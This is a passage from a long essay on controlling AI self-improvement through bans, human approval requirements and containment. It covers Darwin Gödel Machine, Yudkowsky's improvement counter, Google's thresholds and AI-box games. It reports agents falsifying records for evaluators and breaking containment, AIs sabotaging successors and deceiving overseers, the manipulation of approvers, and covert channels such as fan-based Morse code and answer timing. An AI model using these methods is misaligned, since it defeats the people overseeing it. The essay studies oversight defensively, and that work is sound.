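Shao and colleagues tested how much stored memory alone can change an agent's behavior. They gave a coding agent three rounds of ordinary programming tasks and had it write down strategies that worked. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this, and 54.4% with its strategies in the input. The success rate of attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases with the strategies, the agent neither refused nor did what the attacker wanted, apparently because its notes had made it more willing to attempt any request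 but not able to complete every one.

Another of their experiments is closer to manipulation. They gave agents a record of past cases, with people's feedback, and then a new case. In more than 60% of cases, leading 2025 models repeated what had worked before, even though it harmed the user or the business. For example, a medical agent reassured a gunshot victim and suggested deep breathing. The researchers had written these records themselves, but they saw similar results when simulated users supplied the feedback. The agents learned from a few pages of text what people reward, whereas the chatbots that Williams and colleagues studied had learned it through retraining.

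Drexler's separation still holds in a weaker form. Stored memory is a file, so deleting it returns the agent to the version that developers examined. During a long task, however, the agent still learns from everything the engineer writes. A designer who relies on fixed weights therefore also has to limit how long a conversation can last, and the engineer may have to explain the same faulty valve again in each new conversation.

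### Agents that rewrite themselves

Researchers have already built agents that do much of what a ban would forbid. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. Because such proofs are impossible in practice, *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with tests.

The experiment started with a simple coding agent that had two tools and ran on a fixed language model. In each round, a program picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those that score well and have few descendants. The agent studies its performance logs, proposes an improvement and edits its own code. The new version joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, and from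 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages.

The improvements included better editing tools and making several attempts, then choosing the best. They also helped when the agent ran on other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. An ability stored in code can therefore remain after the model that wrote it is replaced, so replacing a model that has learned too much about people might not remove what it learned.

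In that system, people had written the procedure for deciding what to improve. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let the agents edit this procedure too, and gave them tasks outside programming. One task was to predict whether reviewers had accepted a research paper. Accuracy rose from 0 to 71%, but the first agent scored zero only because it answered in the wrong format. The agents also built a persistent memory, in which they recorded, for example, that one version had been "too harsh".

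An agent that predicts reviewers' decisions has at least a simple model of people. These agents improved theirs by rewriting themselves, because agreeing with people's decisions raised their score. The experiment does not show that a system could build such knowledge from nothing, since the underlying language model had already learned a great deal about people.

*Hyperagents* also gives a rough idea of how much a ban would reduce performance. When Zhang and colleagues froze the part of the agent that makes improvements, accuracy on the paper task stayed at 0, and the score on a simulated-robot training task was 0.213 instead of 0.372. But when people adapted the older system's instructions to each task by hand, it reached 59% and 0.348, and the remaining gap was not statistically significant. This supports Drexler's view that development under human direction can keep up if people put in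 the effort, although the hand-adapted agents still edited their own code.

In both projects, the agents ran in sandboxes with time limits, and the researchers recorded every change. In the main experiments, the agents could not alter the rules for selecting and scoring new versions. Researchers found no evidence of harmful behaviour in the 2025 project. However, these safeguards mainly limit an agent's access and do little to limit the skills it can develop. *Hyperagents* warns that the safeguards may become infeasible as agents grow more capable, because the agents could change faster than people can audit them.

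Some newer agents leave even less time for an audit. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a task. An overseer who relies on inspecting each version before use could inspect such a change only after it had taken effect.

### Models that help to build their successors

Some companies already rely on their models to develop the next ones. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The company says that the estimate relies on ratings by its own models, that people supervised the work, and that the share was under 1% in February. If Anthropic banned this kind of help, people would have to take back the lead on about a quarter of this work while competitors carried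 on as before.

The version of Claude that customers use does not rewrite itself, and in that respect its development resembles the separate process that Drexler described. But Drexler imagined many specialised services, some of which would criticise the work of others. When one general model leads much of the work on its successor, its mistakes can affect many parts of the process at once. Anthropic has described a future in which AI improves itself, limited only by computing power. Rare cases of misalignment could then compound, as The Decoder reports, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them". Approval requirements are meant to specify who may authorise each step.

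### Whether an AI would want to improve itself

A ban on self-modification might matter less if capable systems had their own reasons not to change. Peter Salib, a law professor, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that most systems able to improve themselves would have such reasons, because a more capable AI threatens its predecessor in the same way it threatens people.

Suppose an AI makes paperclips by bending wire, and trains a more capable successor. If the successor earns credit only for its own paperclips, the two will compete for metal. Even if they share the same measure of success, the successor may learn a different goal. It might discover that casting paperclips scores better and come to value casting, while the first AI values bending. The first AI can't prevent this by copying its goals into the successor, because those goals are spread over billions of weights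 that it can't interpret.

Whether an AI would hesitate depends on the order in which it becomes able to do three things: improve itself, recognise the danger, and align a successor with its own goals. Salib considers all six orders. He expects AI to recognise the danger first, learn to improve itself next and solve alignment last, because most people can understand the danger, few can do leading AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, at least if AI systems can decide. AI systems might also avoid an arms race more easily than people, for example by showing one another their code.

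Salib concedes that people could push AI past this level themselves. They could also improve AI with narrow tools that have no notion of their own goals, but he doesn't count that as self-improvement. Current practice looks more like these exceptions than his main case. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote itself because people built it to, and Claude works on its successor under Anthropic's supervision.

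His argument also applies least to the changes that matter most here, such as keeping a file of notes about the engineer. Retraining could alter an AI's goals, so an AI that wanted to keep them would have reason to hesitate. The notes would help it achieve its goals without changing them.

An AI that feared replacement could be harder to oversee. Salib suggests that such systems might stop people from building better ones by corrupting data, adding bugs to code and producing misleading results. He sees this as a way AI might save humanity from superintelligence. The same fear would also give an AI a reason to deceive the people who decide whether to upgrade it.

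## Requiring human approval before capability grows

An approval requirement lets a system become more capable, but only after named people agree to each step, whereas a ban on self-modification holds it at the abilities it had when developers last examined it. For example, if keeping notes on past reviews would help the reactor AI, it would have to ask permission, and someone at the plant could refuse.

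### Controlled ascent and the Beijing statement

The idea goes back at least to *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), which considers an AI that becomes able to improve itself very quickly before its programmers have finished teaching it how to behave. Yudkowsky suggested asking the AI to wait while they caught up, and called this temporary delay a "controlled ascent". He thought a permanent delay would probably be impossible to justify.

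For early systems he proposed an "improvements counter", ordinary code that counts each improvement a system makes to itself, such as finding a new rule of thumb. The count resets when programmers check the system and confirm that it still seems fine. In his example, a normal day brings 1,000 improvements. At 10,000 unconfirmed improvements the system alerts the programmers, and at 50,000 it stops trying to improve. If automatic learning still pushes the count to 51,000, the system saves its state and shuts down. If the programmers took a two-week holiday, the count would reach only 14,000 at the normal pace, but at four times that pace improvement would stop before they got back.

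Yudkowsky called this a makeshift safeguard. It would miss a system that became dangerous within its first 50,000 improvements, or one that made only a few very large ones. A system able to edit its own code might also remove the counter, "perhaps innocently thinking that it was a bug". He concluded that beyond a certain level of intelligence, the safeguard works only if the AI accepts the reasons for it. Beyond that level, the safeguard depends on the AI's motives and is no longer an architectural limit.

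In March 2024, scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing agreed on a short list of red lines. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) includes the rule that no AI should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The rule also covers building other AI systems of similar or greater ability. Because it requires assistance as well as approval, a person has to do part of the work, so forged approval would not be enough. The statement puts the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show through tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs that their systems will not cross the line.

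The statement leaves open how specific an approval has to be. Anthropic's staff supervise the research that Claude leads, but supervising a project does not necessarily mean approving each improvement that comes out of it.

### The procedure, step by step

A complete approval procedure has six steps. Most of them have a counterpart in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's policy on severe risks from its most advanced models.

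1. Define the capability. For the reactor AI, it might be the ability to predict which reports the engineer will question. Google's threshold for harmful manipulation is the ability to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, to a degree that could reasonably be expected to add to severe harm.

2. Measure it. Google runs what it calls early warning evaluations, and tries to give the model the tools and computing power that later users might give it.

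3. Stop at a threshold. The threshold has to be lower than the dangerous level, because a system can improve between tests. If 60 points on a test would be dangerous and models gain up to 10 points between tests, work has to stop at 50. Google sets "alert thresholds" for this reason, but reaching one leads to further analysis and a response plan, which may or may not include a halt. If the analysis finds the danger still distant, Google may raise the alert threshold.

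4. Present evidence. For a model that has reached a critical level, Google's staff supplement their risk assessment with a safety case.

5. Decide. At Google, an internal governance body determines whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

6. Reverse the decision if it was wrong. Google may revise its safety cases and safeguards after a release. Removing an ability is much harder than revising a document, since unlearned abilities usually return after brief retraining. Going back to a saved earlier version is more dependable. Even that does not recall copies that other people have made, or delete programs that the newer version wrote.

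### Approving subjects, models or whole lines of research

In the most detailed version, which Arbital outlined for the behaviorist genie, people approve each new subject that a system takes up. An approver would only need to notice that a study of engineers' reading habits is about engineers and not heat flow, without foreseeing how the reactor AI might use it. This works only for a system that takes up subjects one at a time, whereas a language model learns about valves and the people who repair them from the same documents.

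Company thresholds apply to whole models, so they require far fewer decisions. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced its threshold for harmful manipulation that September and still called it exploratory in March 2026 (Google DeepMind, 2026). The version of the framework published in April warns that it may change substantially.

This threshold does less to protect overseers than its name suggests. It covers people who misuse a model to manipulate others on a large scale, but not a model that manipulates its own developers. When a model reaches the threshold, Google must reduce the risk of misuse to an acceptable level before releasing it externally, but can keep developing it and using it internally as long as its weights are secure enough. The model could therefore keep getting better at manipulation inside the company, where its overseers work.

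A separate threshold for "stealth and situational awareness" is more relevant. A model reaches it when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that, without further safeguards, Google can't rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. Google then reviews the risk periodically, including from high-risk internal use, but reaching the threshold does not halt further development either. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the latest version an improvement, but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

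Governments could set limits that no company can waive. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes hard caps on the computation that developers may use to train and run AI. He argues that caps on training would keep systems from becoming too powerful, and caps on operation would keep them from running too fast. Laws would impose the caps, and security features in AI chips would help enforce them. He thinks this is feasible because only a handful of companies make the chips.

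A chip that counts operations has an advantage over a human approver because a well-written report can't sway it. But computation is an indirect measure of ability. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved by rewriting its own code while its language model stayed unchanged, so a cap on training alone would not have restricted its progress. People also set the caps, and a capable system might persuade them to raise the limits.

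In the United States, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had made safety rules, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Developers would then have to submit plans before starting work and get the department's final approval before public release. The bill would also ban any system with certain "precursor" traits, including the capacity to deceive humans or to modify its own functions. Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, adds that the department would monitor leading systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison.

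The bill's definitions are very broad. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion article in Reason, points out that a precursor trait is anything that "could lead to" superintelligence, and that one of the six listed traits is the capacity to automate AI research. The sponsors' press release describes current models as already able to do this. Read strictly, the trait of deceiving humans might also cover the small chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained in 2024, which learned to report failed bookings as successful. A workable definition would have to specify how often a system deceives people, about what, and under what conditions.

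Casar has also called for a "skinny bill" limited to recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He thinks it might win some Republican support. Asked how a ban on recursive self-improvement would work, he referred to the broader bill, which, according to *Reason*, mentions the term once and never defines it. Another member of Congress, Ro Khanna, has planned a similar bill, the Human Control Over AI Act, which would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*).

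| Version | Who approves | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Each new subject | People watching the system | A design on paper |
| Google's thresholds | Internal governance bodies | Company policy; the manipulation threshold is exploratory |
| Compute caps | Governments set the limit and chips help enforce it | A proposal |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | A new federal department | Introduced in September; not law |
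| Casar's ban on recursive self-improvement | Not yet specified | A priority for the next Congress |
| Khanna's bill | Not yet specified | Planned as of late September |

American bills lapse at the end of each Congress, so Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce theirs if it does not pass by early January 2027. Of the versions in the table, only Google's is in operation, and it does not require approval for capability growth itself.

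### When the approver is the target

An objection to all of these versions is that the system might also manipulate the person who approves, and the evidence may come from the system itself. Suppose the reactor AI asks to keep notes on past reviews and submits a report showing that this would save the engineer an hour a day. If the AI can already predict which arguments the engineer finds convincing, the engineer's approval is weak evidence that the notes are safe.

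Developers already rely on evidence of this kind. Anthropic used ratings by its own models to estimate how much research Claude leads. In the incident that METR and Redwood Research investigated, OpenAI's agents falsified records that they expected an evaluator to inspect.

Yudkowsky described an extreme form of the problem in 2001. Beyond what he called the "Bayesian Boundary", an AI understands its programmers so well that it can predict everything they will tell it, so their instructions give it no new information. A yes-or-no answer gives an AI one bit of information if it considers approval and refusal equally likely, but only about 0.08 bits on average if it is already 99% sure of the answer. This did not alarm Yudkowsky, because a friendly AI would do whatever its programmers would have told it to do for good reasons, but people who don't yet know whether their AI is friendly can't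 rely on that.

Still, being able to predict approvers does not by itself let an AI get around an approval requirement. If the AI correctly predicts a refusal, it will be refused unless it can change the outcome, for example by choosing what the approver reads, when a request arrives or which requests to make. Most replies to the objection try to take these choices away from the AI.

One reply is to decide before the ability exists. Plant managers could rule, before installing the reactor AI, that it may never keep notes on individual engineers. The AI cannot have manipulated a decision that people made before it existed. The requirement in Sanders and Casar's bill for plans before development has the same advantage. But developers often discover a model's abilities only after training, so they can't write a rule for each one in advance. People also have to interpret old rules in new situations,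 and can repeal them. An early decision protects overseers only if changing it is harder than making a new one, for instance because a change requires a vote by people who have no contact with the system.

IDAIS included a separate red line against deception, under which no AI should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines. An approval requirement depends on this condition, but a deceptive system could also mislead whoever has to certify that it meets the condition. Certification is most credible if it starts with a system too weak to deceive anyone and continues through small, well-tested steps.

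Approvers can also insist on evidence the system did not produce. They could check the reactor AI's claims against temperature sensors it can't write to, and what it has learned against the developer's record of its training data. Outside evaluators can provide such evidence too. Reason reports that METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's use in research. That is better evidence than a model's rating of its own contribution. However, evaluators still rely on observing a model's behaviour, and a model that recognises a test may hold back.

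Rotating approvers limits what a system can learn about any one of them. An engineer who reviews 20 reports a day over 250 working days gives the reactor AI 5,000 examples of their decisions. If 50 engineers take turns, each gives it only 100. The AI still gets 5,000 examples from the group, so it can still learn the habits the engineers share. An engineer who sees the plant one week a year may also know too little about it to spot a bad request.

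Separating the approvers' roles may help more. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes at least three layers of oversight. At the plant, the engineer would decide on individual requests, a developer would study patterns over weeks, and a compliance officer would enforce the rules. The developer might notice that the engineer's approval rate had climbed from 60% to 95% while the designs had not improved, which nobody could see from a single request. This works only if the three use different evidence, because a misleading summary by the AI could fool everyone who relied on it.

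Finally, developers can treat unanswered requests as refused. In Yudkowsky's counter, for example, improvement stops if the programmers don't respond. The system then gains nothing from flooding its approvers with requests or waiting until they are on holiday. It can still gain by persuading them, and if refusals stop useful work, the approvers' employer may press them to approve.

### How many approvals people can give

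Approving every new subject could require an enormous number of decisions. Arbital's hypothetical AI would make a new request every second, or 86,400 a day. If its approvers wrongly approved only one request in 10,000, they would make about nine mistakes a day. To make only one a year, they would need an error rate below one in 31 million.

One in 10,000 is optimistic. It would be the overall rate if one request in a hundred deserved refusal and the approvers caught 99% of those. Wen and colleagues found that evaluators approved between 30% and 47% of wrong outputs even before training made the models more convincing. Approvers who missed 30% of bad requests would let through about 260 a day.

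Requiring two people to approve each request helps much less if they tend to make the same mistakes. If each wrongly approves one request in 10,000 and their mistakes are independent, both will wrongly approve the same request once in 100 million, or roughly once every three years. But if both tend to skim appendices, and the second person therefore wrongly approves half of the requests that the first wrongly approves, about four mistakes get through every day.

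Company thresholds avoid this load because they require only a few large decisions, but the risk of error still grows with each one. If developers approve ten upgrades, and each decision independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%.

The decisions are unlikely to be independent when the same system prepares every request and remembers the answers, because each answer teaches it something about its approvers. If the chance of error rose by one percentage point with each decision, from 1% for the first to 10% for the tenth, the chance of at least one error would be about 43%. A single mistake can also make later ones more likely. If the engineer wrongly lets the reactor AI study how people read reports, every later request will come from a system that is better at writing reports.

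If requests are refused unless a person approves them, a heavy load makes a system slow instead of unsafe. Ten people working eight-hour days and spending five minutes on each request could examine 960 of the 86,400, and the other 99% would be refused. The system should not influence which 960 they examine, or it could pick the ones most likely to be approved. Few customers would want such a slow system, so its developers would probably approve whole categories of request at once. That reduces the load, but a harmful request could then be approved because it resembles harmless ones.

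### What long use does to approvers

These calculations treat an approver's skill as constant, but it may decline. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper that draws on other researchers' studies and reports no new experiment, argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". It describes "approval fatigue", in which people who have to keep granting an agent permission stop paying attention to what they are permitting. It also revives Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation about industrial automation that the more a machine does by itself, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to take over.

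Some of the studies they cite bear more directly on approval than others. One found that experienced programmers supervising coding agents treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Their task resembles an approver's, and Wen and colleagues showed how training can exploit a similar reliance on simple tests. The programmer study shows that overseers take shortcuts, but not that long use of AI caused them. Other studies link sustained use of AI to weaker critical thinking and reduced vigilance. Another found less connectivity in the brains of people who wrote essays with a language model, which Mitchell and colleagues call initial evidence. That finding is only distantly related to whether an engineer will notice a dangerous request.

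Decline is therefore plausible, and research on older kinds of automation supports it, but nobody can yet reliably estimate its size among people who approve new AI capabilities. A good study would follow the same approvers for months, mix in requests they should refuse, and compare them with people who do similar work without AI.

Gaube and colleagues, who also offer a framework and not new evidence, warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. To intervene effectively, an overseer needs enough understanding to see when to act and the power to do it. An engineer who has thirty seconds to review each request, and whose manager overrules most refusals, lacks both the understanding and the power.

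Mitchell and colleagues recommend adding pauses at important decisions, training overseers to recognise fatigue, rotating them to protect their attention, and having them keep practising the underlying work. For example, an engineer who approves the reactor AI's designs should still design some cooling systems without it, which uses up some of the time the AI was supposed to save.

Developers could also check approvers' alertness by planting requests that deserve refusal. If an approver refused all 300 planted requests, developers could be about 95% confident that the approver misses fewer than 1% of such requests. But people would have written those requests. A manipulative system would choose the wording most likely to get its requests past that particular approver, who could miss far more of them.

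Careless approvals can also affect the next model. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which the developer trains on a tired engineer's approvals, and the next version of the reactor AI learns to write reports that a tired engineer is likely to approve.

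## Restricting what the system can say to its overseers

If a developer cannot tell whether the earlier limits have worked, or starts with a language model that already knows a great deal about people, the fallback is containment: running the system so that it can affect the world only through channels its operators have chosen. For example, the reactor AI might send a single number instead of having a daily chat with the engineer.

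### Confined programs and oracles

In 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson asked how to run an untrusted program without letting it leak information to anyone but its caller. Yampolskiy traces AI containment to this question in *The AI containment problem*. Lampson distinguished legitimate channels, such as a text terminal, from covert channels, which the designers never meant to carry information. For example, a program that controls a processor's cooling fan could use it to send Morse code. A limit on what the reactor AI may tell the engineer therefore has to cover everything about the machine that a person or another computer can observe.

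Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, analysed ways of controlling an oracle, an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions, and found that even this narrow design presents considerable difficulties. A companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, warns that people can fall into traps, give in to social engineering (being talked into a breach of security), or come to depend on the oracle. It still rates oracles as "strictly safer" than AI systems that can act freely, and recommends further precautions. Dependence doesn't require any bad intent, since an engineer who has followed good advice for a year may stop checking it.

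An oracle that answers in free text can still choose its words. Yampolskiy (2012), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, responded to Chalmers's idea of a sealed world with a protocol that removes this choice. Operators would ask only "safe questions", which people could answer themselves given enough time and whose possible answers look equally likely beforehand. In Yampolskiy's example, a scientist has two candidate cures for cancer, each of which would take about three years to develop and test. The AI indicates which to try first.

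If exactly one of the two cures works, a scientist who picks at random will need either three or six years, with an average of four and a half. The system's answer is a single bit, which is too short to contain an argument. A correct answer reduces the time to three years, and a false one increases it to six, which could also have happened through bad luck.

The protection weakens with repetition. An AI that answered twenty such questions could pick the worse option every time, whereas coin tosses would do so only about once in a million. Good safe questions are also hard to find, because people rarely have two well-understood options and no idea which is better. And if the answers are useful, the operators may want to ask for more than the protocol allows.

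### Counting the bits

Suppose the reactor AI may answer only by choosing one of 1,000 approved valve settings. Each answer can carry log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, so 100 answers can carry about 1,000 bits. That is enough to spell about 210 letters and spaces, or about 35 words. A program with access to the plant's records might be able to decode such a message, though nobody would read a list of valve settings as a sentence.

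The bit count limits how much harm the AI can add by choosing its answers. If the operators instead picked an answer at random from the same list of 1,000, and the engineer acted on it in the same way, the random pick would be the AI's worst answer one time in 1,000. So if random picks would lead to disaster once in a billion times, the AI's choice could raise the risk to one in a million at most. But 100 answers allow 10³⁰⁰ sequences, so the same reasoning rules out almost nothing for the whole series.

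It also gives no protection when one of the permitted answers is itself dangerous. If one of the 1,000 settings would burst a pipe, a random choice would burst it one time in 1,000, but an AI that wanted to burst it could do so at the first opportunity. A wrong yes to "Is it safe to restart?" carries at most one bit and could destroy the plant. A narrow channel makes it hard for an AI to argue, flatter or hide a weakness in an appendix, but the AI could still give 99 good answers and then a false one.

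Covert channels increase the number of bits the system can send. If the engineer can see in which second of a minute an answer arrives, the timing can carry almost 6 more bits. Operators can prevent this by releasing every answer at a fixed time.

Overseers also face pressure to widen the channel deliberately, because an engineer who receives only a number can't tell why the AI chose it and will reasonably ask for an explanation. At the same rate of just under five bits per letter, a 500-word explanation can carry as much information as 1,400 valve settings, and its wording can influence the engineer's judgement. Later proposals aim to make longer answers safer by designing oracles that have no stake in how people respond to those answers.

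### Containers and what they cost

Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, set out requirements for a container in which developers could test an artificial general intelligence before using it. They thought the tests themselves might be dangerous, because a sufficiently capable system could have reasons to tamper with its test environment, copy itself onto the internet or persuade its developers to do something risky. They considered restricting the system to multiple-choice output effective, but at a large loss of usefulness. They also argued that developers should stop holding two-way conversations with a system once it passes a certain level of capability.

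Their follow-up, *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), treats a container as a tool for testing, not a long-term solution. It distinguishes three levels of containment by how much inconvenience developers would tolerate.

| Level | Examples | Who might accept the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Firewalls, virtual machines, keeping sensitive material out of the data | Developers who think human-level AI is still far off |
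| Medium | No information about researchers carried over between runs, extra supervisors whom the developers test with drills | Responsible developers who think their system may be near human level |
| Heavy | A few yes-or-no answers, shuffled before release; computation on encrypted data; a data centre in a very inaccessible place | Developers of a superintelligence, if they can afford to fall behind their competitors |

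Babcock and colleagues propose withholding books on psychology, negotiation and salesmanship from a contained AI, along with personal information about the researchers. They argue that this can work because developers control everything a contained AI learns from. In computer security, by contrast, defences that depend on an attacker's ignorance are distrusted because attackers usually find out. Withholding this information conflicts with efforts to teach an AI what people value, because the same information helps with manipulation. It is also too late to withhold it from a model that has already learned from most of the internet.

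The container itself may fail. In 2017, Babcock and colleagues found that every major sandboxing and virtualisation product they examined had suffered critical security flaws in the previous two years. They therefore recommended several dissimilar layers of containment, with alarms to detect an AI that has broken through one of them. Disconnecting the machine from the internet is not enough, because the AI could still falsify the tests or tamper with the monitoring. The agents that broke out of containment during OpenAI's tests also falsified records for a supposed evaluator.

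People are easier to protect in one respect, because only a few need to deal with the AI directly and the developer can select and train them carefully. But Babcock and colleagues point out that the AI might find ways to reach people outside this group. An untrained cleaner, for example, won't know that plugging in a particular cable matters.

### Using the system only a few times

Containment that will probably fail eventually may still last long enough to be useful. *Catching Treacherous Turn* (Turchin, 2021) compares containment to the layered defences of a nuclear power plant and proposes using a powerful AI only a limited number of times, calling each use an "AI-tick". If each tick answers one question and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 90% after 1,000 questions (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) and about 37% after 10,000.

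Turchin argues that some of the most valuable problems may need only a limited number of answers. A self-driving car makes decisions every second, and he estimates that its fatal mistakes must be rarer than about one in three billion. An oracle that helped find a treatment for ageing might need to answer only a few hundred questions, so developers could accept a much higher risk per answer.

The risk per answer is hard to know. To be 95% confident that it is below 1 in 10,000, developers would need about 30,000 trials without a catastrophe, thirty times as many as the plan allows. They could test weaker systems instead, but those might be safe only because they are weaker. The calculation also assumes that every use has the same independent chance of an accident. An AI waiting for a good opportunity would not fail at random, and a limit of 1,000 uses would give it 1,000 opportunities to choose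 from. Turchin accepts that containment would not hold a superintelligence, and thinks that an oracle far above human intelligence would be unsafe to run even once.

He also suggests using the oracle less often by having it write a narrower program, such as one that searches for drugs to extend life. Writing the program counts as one use, but a program of 10,000 characters can carry about 66,000 bits, as much as 6,600 choices from the list of valve settings. Fewer uses make the system safer only if each answer stays small or people can check its contents.

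### The box experiments

Most of the evidence about whether people could keep a persuasive AI confined comes from a role-playing game. One person plays the AI, another plays a gatekeeper who can release it, and they exchange typed messages. Yudkowsky devised the game in 2002 in reply to people who said no AI could ever talk them into releasing it. He played the AI against Nathan Russell in March of that year and David McFadzean in July, and both released him, though he had offered to pay them $10 and $20 respectively if they held out.

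The rules Yudkowsky later wrote down require the gatekeeper to keep talking for an agreed minimum time, with two hours recommended. They forbid bribes and threats outside the game, and a release counts only if it is voluntary. The gatekeeper may resist in any way, including by ignoring the arguments or stepping out of character, but may not consult anyone. The players may reveal only the result unless both agree to share more. Yudkowsky wanted this secrecy so that nobody could read the winning argument and decide it would not have worked on them.

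Yudkowsky played three more games, for stakes of up to $5,000. *Shut up and do the impossible!*, his essay about the experiments, says he won the first and lost the other two, then stopped. Even the small stakes are uncertain. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Nate Soares, he recalls a bet in which the other player risked $20 and he risked nothing.

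Others have repeated the game with mixed results. Justin Corwin played the AI in 26 games with no time limit, against people he had approached himself. Bloom and Multicore report in *AI Boxing (Containment)* that both he and Yudkowsky won many games but not all. A player called Tuxedage lost as the AI in January 2013, won later that year and then reported losing two more games. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage asked for $300 per further game, plus $450 for a win, but described AI victories as the exception. A more recent account, *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, describes another gatekeeper's defeat.

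Some gatekeepers who felt sure of themselves gave in to an ordinary human being in these games, so being unable to imagine being persuaded doesn't make someone safe from persuasion. The games can't show how often this would happen. Yudkowsky won three games out of five, which would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95% even if his opponents had been a random sample. They were not, since his later policy was to play only against people who recommended boxing and could not imagine how an AI would persuade them. Successes may also attract more attention than failures. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

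The game differs from real containment in ways that favour each side. A gatekeeper in the game knows that releasing the AI will harm nobody, while a real one might have a great deal to lose. But the person playing the AI has only a few hours and no superhuman abilities, while a real AI might have years. The rules also exclude accidental releases. Babcock and colleagues noted in 2017 that nobody had studied how an AI might get people to release it by accident.

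The games also do not test a narrow channel. A player who typed 40 words a minute for half of a two-hour game would send 2,400 words, which can carry nearly 70,000 bits. The gatekeepers' defeats are therefore a good reason to avoid free conversation with a system that might be manipulative, but they are little evidence against an oracle that can only choose a valve setting. Yudkowsky suggested testing committees of gatekeepers, which would provide better evidence about approval by several people. A useful study would recruit gatekeepers at random, register every game in advance and compare free text with fixed answers.

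### Alice's hands

Yudkowsky and Soares make a more general argument, which would hold even if gatekeepers were impossible to persuade. Suppose an AI may talk only to one person, Alice, and people hope to get revolutionary technology from it through her. Alice will have to do many things she doesn't fully understand, because the AI is designing things that no person could have designed. By following its instructions, she lets it act in the world, even if she never decides to release it.

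An AI that can't affect the world is safe but useless, and it can use any channel for doing good to do harm as well. At the plant, the engineer might refuse every request to connect the AI to the internet but still build the cooling system it designed. If the design has a hidden flaw, keeping the AI disconnected will not prevent the accident.

They also think the debate has become rather quaint, because developers are not trying to keep their systems in boxes. Companies connect models to the internet, let them run code, and give them access to people's emails, photos and calendars, because models with more access make more money. This produces far more interactions than people can monitor. In their view, a company that held back would lose control of the future to a more reckless competitor.

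This is strong evidence about what companies do when nothing prevents them, but it doesn't show that containment is impossible. Babcock and colleagues had in mind containing a new model during testing, which a developer can do even if it plans to connect the model to the internet later. Regulators could also require containment for certain tasks, such as the engineer's work with the reactor AI, which doesn't require access to anyone's email.

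The dilemma is weaker than it looks because it depends on people being unable to tell a good answer from a bad one. For some questions, they can easily tell. If the AI finds two large numbers whose product is a given number, anyone can check the answer by multiplying them. If it produces a maintenance schedule, a simple program can confirm that every valve gets its inspection and that no two jobs need the same crane.

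Formal proofs are the clearest case. A proof checker is a program that tests every step of a proof against fixed rules, which doesn't take extraordinary ability even if finding the proof does. Suppose the reactor AI writes the software for an emergency shutdown system, together with a proof that the software will send the signal to close the valve within two seconds of any temperature reading above 350 degrees. Persuasive wording has no effect on whether the checker accepts the proof.

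A container could delete a mathematical proof once the checker had accepted it, so that people learned only that the theorem was true. The AI could withhold a proof it had found, but it could not get a false theorem accepted as long as the checker worked correctly. Such an oracle could be useful and hard to abuse. If the AI produces software instead, the operators have to keep the program, so they also need to prove that it does nothing harmful.

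Someone still has to write the statement that the AI proves. The proof about the shutdown system doesn't show that the sensor works or that 350 degrees is the right limit, and an AI that helped choose the limit could mislead the engineer about it. Many of the things people most want from AI are also hard to check. Nobody can formally prove that a new drug is safe for people with kidney disease, and Yudkowsky and Soares compare verifying a superintelligence's invention to understanding a machine built by hostile aliens. Containment is therefore more promising for mathematics and some kinds of engineering than for medicine or politics.

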